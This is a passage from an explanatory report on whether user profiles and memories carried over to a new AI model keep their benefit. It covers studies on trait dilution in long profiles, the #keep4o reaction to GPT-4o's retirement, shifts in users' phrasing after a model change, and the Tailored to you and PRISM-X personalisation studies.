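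Zhou and colleagues also found that putting a trait into a full profile of a person reduced its effect in the base models to between 2 and 10% of its effect in isolation. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a new model may respond strongly to "wants short answers" on its own but barely respond to it within a long imported memory.

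These results don't mean that a text profile is useless to a new model, because a profile can improve that model's answers on average even if its individual lines have different effects than before. Zhou and colleagues also asked models to answer as a person would, which is a different task from assisting that person. A model could be poor at guessing how a cautious retiree would vote and still be good at giving her short answers. The forced choice between two options also doesn't measure how a description changes longer writing.

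### How users experience the change

Neither experiment surveyed users about their satisfaction after a model swap, and no 2026 study appears to have measured that satisfaction with the profile held fixed. The closest evidence covers only parts of the question.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026. People who wanted to keep the model cited how it interacted with them, their relationship with it, and doubts about its replacement. Some felt they had lost something even though they could stay with the same provider and so didn't have to export any memories.

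The posts can't show how common this reaction was, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu's analysis also doesn't separate what a better profile could have preserved from what belonged to GPT-4o itself. It does complicate the case against carrying over old habits, since one user may want to keep a style that another wants to leave behind. A user who wants to keep a style could describe it in her profile or include a few answers she liked.

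Users change their behaviour too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing of requests hardly varied in their last sessions with the old model, but it varied significantly more with the new one, about as much as when a typical user first explores an assistant. Preferences expressed to the old model may therefore partly reflect its faults. For example, someone who asked a long-winded assistant for shorter answers may not want shorter answers from a concise one.

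Two other studies concern personalisation in general rather than a change of model. *Tailored to you* (2026) examined the effects of personalisation over time. It gave the assistant a summary of the user's past conversations in one condition and the user's survey answers in another. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM study, whose earlier ratings were available for personalisation. Each person rated four models from 0 to 100: one without personalisation, one fine-tuned on everybody's preferences, one fine-tuned with individual preference weights, and one personalised through its prompt.

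The PRISM-X design could be adapted to test a model swap. The same people, without knowing which version they were using, would rate the new model in the three conditions needed to calculate the share of the benefit retained. If they also rated the old model, their ratings would show whether a profile that retained most of its benefit also left users as satisfied as before.
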